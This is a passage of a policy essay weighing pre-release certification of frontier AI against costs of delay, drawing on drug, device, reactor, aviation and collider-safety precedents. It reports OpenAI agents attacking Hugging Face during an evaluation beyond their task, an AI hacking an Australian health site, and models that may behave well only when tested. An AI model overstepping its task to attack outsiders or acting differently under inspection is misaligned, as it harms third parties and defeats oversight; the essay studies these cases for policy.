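Waiting is worth nearly twice as much. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after $20 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth $94 billion and would be the better choice. If nobody learned anything during the extra year, waiting would be worth only $35.5 billion, because the developer would face the same risk a year later. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the extra year has at least a 19% chance of exposing the flaw.

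Whether a developer can reverse a release depends partly on how it distributes the model. A company can switch off a chatbot it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the two are equally dangerous, the case for waiting is stronger for the downloadable model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains his change of mind in similar terms. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models, he writes, are an almost endless "gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to do research during a delay, but a much weaker reason to make a finished model wait for approval.

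### When precaution forbids everything

Delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which people should not act until someone has shown that the action is safe. He argued that the principle rules out every option, because inaction also has dangers. A government that followed it could not release a model that might help start a pandemic, but it also could not withhold a model that might help stop one.

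Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a narrower form of precaution, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Under this principle, governments should take special measures against a risk with a catastrophic worst case, even when nobody can estimate its probability reliably. They should include a disaster's knock-on effects, such as panic and economic collapse, and be willing to pay a premium for protection, as people do when they buy insurance. Where they can't assign probabilities at all, it may sometimes make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. But they must count what the protection costs and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

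For AI, that last condition is the hardest to meet. Amodei himself worries that if democratic countries don't build the technology, authoritarian powers will. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and makes society less resilient. Both are reasonable objections to a required test that one country applies alone, or that only the richest companies can pass. They have less force against a test that many developers can take and that rival countries also use.

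Sunstein's rule compares worst cases, and the worst case of release may be worse than that of delay, because extinction is permanent while a country can sometimes regain a technological lead. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. It says extinction could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI. For someone who holds that view, certification is too weak, because no developer could honestly produce the evidence it requires.

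### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest sign that the dangers are real is that AI agents have already carried out attacks without instructions. Amodei writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

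Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says less severe incidents have happened there too.

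The attack is strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal by harmful means that nobody requested, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity. The company had to find any such activity before it could correct it.

Hinton's system would have come too late to stop the attack, as would approval of applications. A drug in trials affects only the volunteers who take it, but these agents reached outsiders.

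The incident is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. According to Amodei, and to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents were trying to do well on an evaluation, not to harm people. A hijacked internet would be worse than any past software failure and could kill patients in hospitals, but people could disconnect machines and rebuild them. Killing everyone would take several further steps that no AI has come close to taking.

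Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined some of those steps in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the planet, and found that killing everyone by any of these means would be very difficult because people are so numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave 800,000 survivors. Vermeer did not rule extinction out, but he thought an AI would have to intend it, gain control of physical systems and keep operating without human help.

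His analysis is a good answer to people who treat extinction as the obvious result of losing control of AI, but it does little to support lax standards, because a plague that left only 800,000 people alive would still be by far the worst event in history.

### Are estimates of extinction risk any use?

In the 2025 interview with Russell, the journalist listed several executives' estimates of the chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's comparison to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers has a 17% chance of dying, which is near the middle of the executives' range.

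The executives' figures are not directly comparable with Russell's limit. They cover catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction, and have no stated period, whereas his limit is for extinction within one year. But even if a 20% risk were spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the figures altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no comparable theory, so they rely on personal judgment. A forecaster's good record on ordinary events is little evidence of accuracy on very rare ones. Someone who gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance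 is 0.01% will usually see none of them happen, and so will still look accurate.

The estimates also vary a great deal. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Even the lower figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, some 5,000 times Russell's limit, but this comparison is meaningful only if the estimates have some basis.

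In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell admits that he can't say where other people's widely quoted estimates come from. His best reply, which doesn't rely on those estimates, is that nothing these experts say gives any reason to believe the risk is close to 1 in 100 million. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton also thinks experts are guessing at the odds, yet considers the risk significant. On this view, ignorance about the danger is a reason to ask the developer for evidence.

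Taken too far, that reply would let anyone block a technology by imagining a disaster. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Critics of AI therefore need to give reasons to think the disasters they describe could happen, and developers can't rely only on the fact that none has happened yet.

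For AI, the critics can point to actual cases of agents attacking outside targets, and there is no reassuring natural evidence like that from cosmic rays. Many people who build the systems share the concern. According to AInauten's *Experts are warning*, Russell drew attention in another Guardian article to an open letter signed by 1,367 researchers and engineers, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatures show that the worry is common among informed people, though they don't measure the risk. This evidence justifies asking developers how they would prevent particular disasters, but it is not enough to calculate how much safety to demand.

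### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), conservatively estimated that extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives. Multiplying that by Russell's annual limit of 1 in 100 million gives an expected loss of 100 million lives a year. By this reckoning, Russell's limit is far too lax, and almost any sacrifice to tighten it would be worthwhile. Someone could use the same method to demand huge sums for guarding against a danger that has a one in a trillion chance of being real.

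If we count only people alive today, a one in a trillion annual chance of extinction means less than one expected death a century, which governments can reasonably ignore. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 means 400,000 expected deaths a year, about a third of the number who die on the world's roads. If that estimate is even roughly right, the danger deserves serious regulation for the same reason that traffic does. The case for strict evidence doesn't depend on counting future generations, though they may well matter too.

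Tiny probabilities deserve the same suspicion when a developer offers one as proof of safety. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case would be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about

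0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

That is 1,000 times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Refining the calculation to reach 1 in a billion would hardly reduce the overall risk. Independent reviewers who look for mistakes in the argument could reduce it a great deal, and so could a second safeguard that still works if the argument for the first one is wrong.

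## What would the stricter standard cost?

Independent reviewers and extra safeguards cost money, and waiting for approval delays release. Drug companies, reactor builders and avionics suppliers have paid for this kind of evidence for decades, but estimates of the total cost are still poor. Company accounts also omit the loss to people who would have benefited from a product they never got.

### Two ways for a gate to fail

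A pre-release safety test can pass an unsafe product or fail a safe one. Raising the pass mark makes the first error rarer and the second more common, unless the test also becomes more accurate.

Suppose 100 models come up for approval and two are dangerous. A good test might catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. On average, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so requiring it is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A poor test might catch only half of the dangerous models and fail 20% of the safe ones. It would block 1 dangerous model and 19.6 safe ones on average, so releasing a dangerous model would have to do about 20 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Even the poor test may be worth using if the danger is a pandemic.

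Regulators see the harm from being too lenient more easily than the harm from being too strict. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, points out that newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die waiting for a good one, who are in an "invisible graveyard". On this view, officials protect themselves by being too strict.

Deadlines can instead push regulators to approve too quickly, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the damage from a hasty approval may take years to appear. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more withdrawals and severe safety warnings. The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this finding as statistically insignificant, but the researchers rechecked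 their figures and stood by them, according to CTV News.

With AI, the visibility of the errors may be reversed. Customers notice quickly if they lose a model they already use, such as the two Anthropic models that the US government suspended in June 2026. The harm from a model that writes subtly flawed code may be much harder to trace. One cost of a stricter standard would still be hidden, though, because nobody sees the products that a small company would have built if it could have afforded the approval process.

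### Delayed medicines and harmful ones

In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But the decline began before the law passed, and the number of new drugs also fell in other countries, so the law can't explain all of it.

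How strict the FDA should be depends on the disease. It usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed that error against the harm of rejecting a drug that works. It calculated that the best threshold would be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but only 1.2% for prostate cancer. A single standard can therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

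The most detailed estimates of the harm from delay concern a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which reviews their applications faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that earlier access to drugs was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, or 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It puts the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew at no more than 56,000 years of life.

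The gain is uncertain because Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into years of life, rather than counting lives saved. Their highest figures come from valuing each year at $100,000. At $300,000, which they also considered, the gain shrinks to between 60,000 and 103,000 years.

The estimate of harm may be far too low. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, the drug killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Even if each of them lost only ten years of life, the total loss would exceed the gain from faster review.

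Another FDA official objected that these deaths were estimated with a mathematical model, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. But the example shows how one mistake can outweigh years of good decisions. Philipson and colleagues themselves said that the evidence for the FDA's policies was too weak to pass the FDA's own approval process. All these estimates compare faster review with slower review, so they provide little evidence about the effects of having no review at all.

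### Medical devices

Medical devices provide better evidence because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared the two groups over four decades. When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140% to 315%. The largest increases came from small companies with little regulatory experience.

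When medical devices moved from the FDA's middle regulatory class to its lightest, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32%. Serious injuries and malfunctions also declined. Rogers thinks safety improved partly because manufacturers lost a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them and so were more exposed to lawsuits. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of Rogers's paper, the Brookings Institution economist Fiedler found the safety results for the first group mixed and somewhat noisy.

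These results support relaxing the rules for technologies whose faults engineers already understand. Rogers warns that relaxing them while people are still discovering how a device fails can increase risk, and frontier AI is still at that stage.

Rogers also cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a device in the middle risk class and $75 million for one in the strictest class. A leading AI developer could easily afford either. Delay would cost it more. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, the developer would lose about $830 million in sales for each month of delay, though an older model would make up some of that.

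Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that novel medical devices spend about 34% longer in approval than the first imitator, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. She estimated that the delay cost pioneers 7% of their expected lifetime revenue and found that it made small companies less likely to go first.

### Reactors and flight software

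American nuclear plants became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to tear out and redo finished work, often while paying interest on large loans.

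A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation can also add to indirect expenses, because a rule that changes halfway through construction creates more work for supervisors. South Korea also regulates reactors, but it reduced its costs for decades by building similar plants repeatedly.

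The cost of approval itself is easier to isolate. NuScale, an American reactor company, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application for a small reactor. By the time regulators approved the design, NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another review. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they would face this problem constantly.

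Aviation regulation limits the damage from rule changes. A company that applies for an airliner certificate generally has to meet the rules in force on the day it applies, provided it finishes within five years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an FAA-style regulator of AI, similarly proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements while the model is in training.

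Most published estimates of what certification adds to the cost of avionics software come from people who sell certification services or competing methods. Consultants often say that following the DO-178C standard adds 25% to 40% for an experienced team and 75% to 150% for other teams. Gernot Heiser, whose team built an operating system core and mathematically proved it correct, has estimated that conventional high-assurance software costs about $1,000 per line, compared with $100 to $200 for ordinary code. The estimates differ widely partly because the consultants measure the added cost against software that is already carefully made.

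At $1,000 a line, a desktop operating system with 50 million lines would cost $50 billion. No such estimate is possible for a large AI model, because nobody knows how to trace its behaviour back to requirements.

Certification can also keep safety equipment out of airplanes. Angle-of-attack indicators warn pilots of a stall, but for years few owners of small planes installed them, partly because certified ones were expensive. In 2014 the FAA simplified approval so that more owners would install them. A certification requirement for AI could similarly delay an update that makes a model safer, unless the regulator had a quick way to approve such changes.

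### The case against extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology but asked what would follow if it was wrong. In Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the worry is that AI could start to improve itself and quickly develop frightening abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

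They define an extraordinary intervention by three features. It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened. It places the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest.

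Kapoor and Narayanan's first precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or similar material, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because its basic techniques are widely known. They expect that governments trying to contain AI would need increasingly harsh measures, such as licensing each release, banning downloadable models or restricting where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

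The second precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, proposed building in access for itself, and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The old rules were still causing damage in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force some modern websites and browsers to use the weak keys that American companies had once designed for export.

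Both precedents involved attempts to keep a technology away from people, whereas certification requires the maker to show that a product is safe enough to use. A law like the one Amodei proposes would have the first mark, at least in part. It would have the second for misuse but not for loss of control, because a developer whose own agents attack another company is directly responsible. It would not have the third if Congress passed it in the usual way. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, the law would be less extraordinary than the improvised restrictions of summer 2026.

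### How quickly open models catch up

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical argument is that restrictions gain little time. They wrote that the most capable closed models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap, with the best open models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

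Later measurements vary with the skill and the test:

- On cyberattack skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026.
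- On a general index, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

The true gap may be larger. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

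A lead of a few months over open models can still be valuable if defenders use it. AISI treats it as time for organisations to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. But a three-month review that covered only closed American models would use up nearly all of their lead over Kimi, unless open developers also slowed down because they had less to copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews have so far not covered open models.

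A certification requirement does not lose its value in the same way when the danger is an accident. If a regulator makes one company contain its agents properly, those agents are less likely to escape, whatever anyone else releases.

### Resilience instead

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into helping society withstand attacks. They point out that companies responded to computer worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and fixing software faster, and that governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because the tools were free and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

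For AI, the two would pay for similar testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, while OpenAI's agents were attacking the company, according to The Next Web.

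But publishing a security fix can also expose software to attack. Epoch AI researchers found that another open model, GLM-5.3, could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A technology company might shorten the delay before a published fix is installed, but a hospital with old equipment often can't.

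Resilience is also less useful against harms from which people can't recover. Amodei warns that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. DNA screening could still stop an attack before it starts, so it is worth having alongside a gate.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. Many agencies and local bodies must cooperate, and Congress has to pay for it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They found little federal action even on measures that both sides support. Resilience may cost less than certification, but a government saves nothing by rejecting certification if it also neglects resilience.

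### Who gains from the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Critics say AI companies that ask for regulation are doing the same. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

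Rogers's findings show why the charge is plausible. Established companies learn how to deal with the FDA and can reuse that knowledge for each new product, while a newcomer starts with none. Capture can also happen without anyone planning it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the airplane best. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies it regulated, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

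Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's SB 53. His 2026 plan applies only to models above a threshold of computing power. The threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not one that tries to compete at the frontier. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and would let the government authorise private testers. If developers choose and pay the testers, however, a tester that fails too many models may lose business.

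Approval can also help newcomers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues argued in 2010 that approval gives consumers confidence in products they can't judge for themselves, so more of them buy. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test appliances for a similar reason. A hospital might buy an unknown company's model if a trusted body had examined it. In Rogers's study, though, more companies entered the market when the FDA relaxed its rules, so any such benefit was smaller than the burden of the rules.

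### Stricter for models, faster for medicines

Amodei wants stricter checks on AI models but looser ones on the medicines that AI helps to discover. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Once AI prediction methods are proven, he would let them replace some animal tests and reduce the number of patients in trials.

The two positions are compatible if the case for requiring approval depends on how bad a mistake would be and how well people understand the product. A harmful drug mainly injures the people who take it, whereas a dangerous model can injure people who don't use it. Patients with an untreatable disease also have more to lose from a wrongly blocked drug than most people do from waiting for a better chatbot.

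Amodei's reasons are harder to reconcile. He acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that Anthropic, in following its own safety rules, sometimes spent most of its effort on requirements that turned out not to matter. Both problems would be worse for AI than for drugs, which regulators have studied for decades. He also expects AI to make drugs safer and more predictable, but the FDA should wait for evidence of that before it relaxes its rules.

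The plans to approve drugs faster and certify AI models more strictly also depend on each other. If the FDA used AI to predict whether drugs were toxic, a flaw in one widely used model could cause it to misjudge many drugs at once. Faster drug approval would then be only as reliable as the evidence used to certify the models.

### An FDA for AI, two years on

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered requiring frontier AI models to be approved before release, based at least partly on mandatory experiments. They doubted that simply copying the FDA would suit AI, because the product was hard to define, nobody could put probabilities on the harms, risks might spread from one system to another, and many parties shared the work of building and using a model. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

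*Certified Safe*, from the same year, is more optimistic. It predicts that a regulator would receive few applications, because only the largest and most expensive models would need approval. A rule based on computing power could filter out the rest before anyone paid for a review. But the paper lists the possible weakness of that filter among the plan's main challenges.

Testing has improved since then. AISI now runs models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The harms are also easier to define, since regulators can now study a real failure, the attack on Hugging Face. That attack also confirmed Carpenter and Ezell's concern about risks that spread, because one developer's test damaged another company.

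Limiting certification to the largest models has become less useful. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year earlier or less. The requirement would still cover few companies and cost relatively little, but within about a year, people could run equally capable models at home without anyone's approval.

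## Which technologies does frontier AI most resemble?

People in this dispute have compared AI to airplanes, drugs, reactors, electricity, encryption and the motor in a blender. Each comparison is accurate in some respect and suggests a different rule. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the reference class problem.

### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man who has a lung disease and swims every morning is to die within a year. The death rate is 1 in 200 for men aged 50, 1 in 10 for people with the disease, and 1 in 500 for people who swim every morning. The insurer could look for men who match him in all these respects, but it may have records of only three, all still alive.

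The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866, and it has no general solution. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), finite data does not usually pick out one correct class, and the choice of class can change the estimate dramatically. In *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, someone asking for help on an online forum noted that people can almost always choose a class that gives the result they want.

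The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised estimating an event's probability from the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For frontier AI, the narrowest class is frontier AI itself, which is a few years old and has no record of catastrophes. Any wider class includes things that differ from AI in ways that may matter.

Regulators have an advantage over the insurer because they can ask why a rule worked elsewhere when judging whether it would work for AI. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are causally connected to it. By the same reasoning, a precedent should count to the extent that AI shares the features that made the precedent's rules sensible. Airliners and frontier models are both expensive to develop, but this similarity doesn't support certifying AI, because development cost isn't why governments certify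 airliners.

### Seven features

Three features of a technology affect whether approval before release can work. If its function is fixed, engineers can list its hazards. If they understand how it fails, they can produce evidence that it won't. If only a few parties control its release, a regulator can find them all.

A technology also needs approval more if the worst loss it could cause is large, if recovery is unlikely, if copies spread before anyone can react, or if small accidents don't give warning of large ones.

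The table scores each feature as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). For the worst loss from one accident or flaw, 0 means up to hundreds of deaths, 1 means thousands of deaths or at least $10 billion in damage, and 2 means millions of deaths. The last row adds up the differences between each technology's scores and those of frontier AI, so a lower total means a closer resemblance.

| Feature | Airliners | Reactors | Medicines | Operating systems | Internet | Electricity | Frontier AI |
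|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understood ways of failing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Size of the worst loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of recovery | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed of copying and spread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Control over release by few parties | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance to learn from small accidents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
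| **Total difference from frontier AI** | **11** | **8** | **6** | **4** | **6** | **8** | |

By these scores, operating systems are closest to frontier AI and airliners are furthest from it. The scores are rough judgments, and weighting every feature equally is also a judgment. But changing any one of AI's scores by a point never moves another technology ahead of operating systems, though it sometimes creates a tie.

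### The contested scores

Airliners score 0 for their worst loss. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Aviation's strict rules were written to prevent accidents on that scale, not ones that could kill millions.

Medicines score only 1 for fixed function because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the regulator never considered. About a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs are for such conditions. Companies also sell some drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

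The internet scores lower than operating systems for speed. Microsoft can update hundreds of millions of computers within days, but changing the internet's protocols takes decades. Engineers standardised a new addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s, and many connections still don't use it.

AI's score of 2 for the worst loss is the most disputed. No AI system has caused deaths on that scale, and the score depends mainly on the possibility that a model could help someone start a pandemic. Changing it to 1, as a sceptic might, would make AI's scores even closer to those of operating systems.

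AI scores 1 for recovery because developers can withdraw some models but not the downloadable ones. It scores 1 for control because only a few companies build the most capable models, but other developers release models nearly as good within months.

AI also gets 1 for the chance to learn from small accidents. Several have already happened, including one that Bhardwaj mentions in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, in which an AI hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Developers can study such cases, but a model that recognises tests might behave well in small trials and badly later. In aviation, pilots, mechanics and controllers send NASA roughly 100,000 confidential safety reports a year, and an airplane doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected.

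### What the totals leave out

AI may need stricter regulation than operating systems, even though it closely resembles them. Governments could leave operating systems alone because people usually stopped the damage, repaired it and learned from it. AI differs from operating systems on four rows of the table, and three of them concern those conditions: AI's worst loss may be greater, recovery may be harder, and people may learn less from small accidents. The fourth difference is that engineers understand AI's failures less well, which makes approval more desirable but also harder to base on good evidence.

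The airliner precedent has the opposite weakness. Aviation authorities can demand strong evidence because airliners have a fixed function and well-understood failures, which lets manufacturers supply it. AI scores 0 on both. A government could adopt the FAA's power to refuse approval, but AI developers could not supply most of the kinds of evidence that the FAA relies on.

None of the six technologies scores 2 for its worst loss, so precedents with stakes that high have to come from outside the usual list.

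### Experiments that might have destroyed the world

In July 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues who were planning the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread across the planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this could not happen, but physicists kept checking until the first bomb test on 16 July 1945.

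Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they made assumptions that favoured a disaster. The losses always exceeded the gains, but by a factor of only about 1.6 in the least favourable case. They called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

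Nobody outside the bomb project approved the test. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe objected that no such probability had ever existed, because the disaster was impossible.

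In 1954 the same laboratory, Los Alamos, badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. It expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. Pessimistic assumptions like those in the 1946 report give some protection against such a mistake, whereas a best estimate gives none.

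Particle physicists had better evidence. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory asked four physicists whether its new collider could destroy the Earth. One fear was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The physicists answered with an early form of the cosmic-ray argument, citing the Moon's survival as evidence.

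Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, used related evidence to put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of operation. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied that with 6 billion people alive, even this bound allowed 120 expected deaths. The true risk could be zero, as the CERN physicists believed. Kent's better point was that nobody had decided in advance how small a risk was small enough, so the experiment had no failure target despite its strong evidence.

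Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, but one created in the collider might be slow enough to stay. They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Many of these stars are very old, so either such black holes don't form or they do no harm on any timescale that matters.

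In both cases the people in charge accepted an argument instead of a test, because the test could have caused the catastrophe. That is a useful precedent for AI, but those arguments met a high standard. The bomb physicists had a law of energy balance that held whatever the details of the bomb, and the collider physicists had billions of years of natural experiments. AI developers have no such law or natural experiments for a model's behaviour. They can make comparable arguments only about narrow points, such as that a model on a computer with no network connection can't attack a website.

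CERN and Brookhaven also chose their own reviewers, mostly physicists who wanted such experiments to go ahead. But outsiders could check the collider arguments, because the physicists published them in full.

### Trusting people without proof

An airline can't prove that a pilot will never crash on purpose, and passengers don't expect it to. American airline pilots usually need 1,500 hours of flying experience, a licence, and regular medical and flying checks, and airlines put at least two pilots in the cockpit. Society deals with surgeons, bank traders and reactor operators in much the same way, by checking their backgrounds, licensing them, limiting what they may do alone and supervising them.

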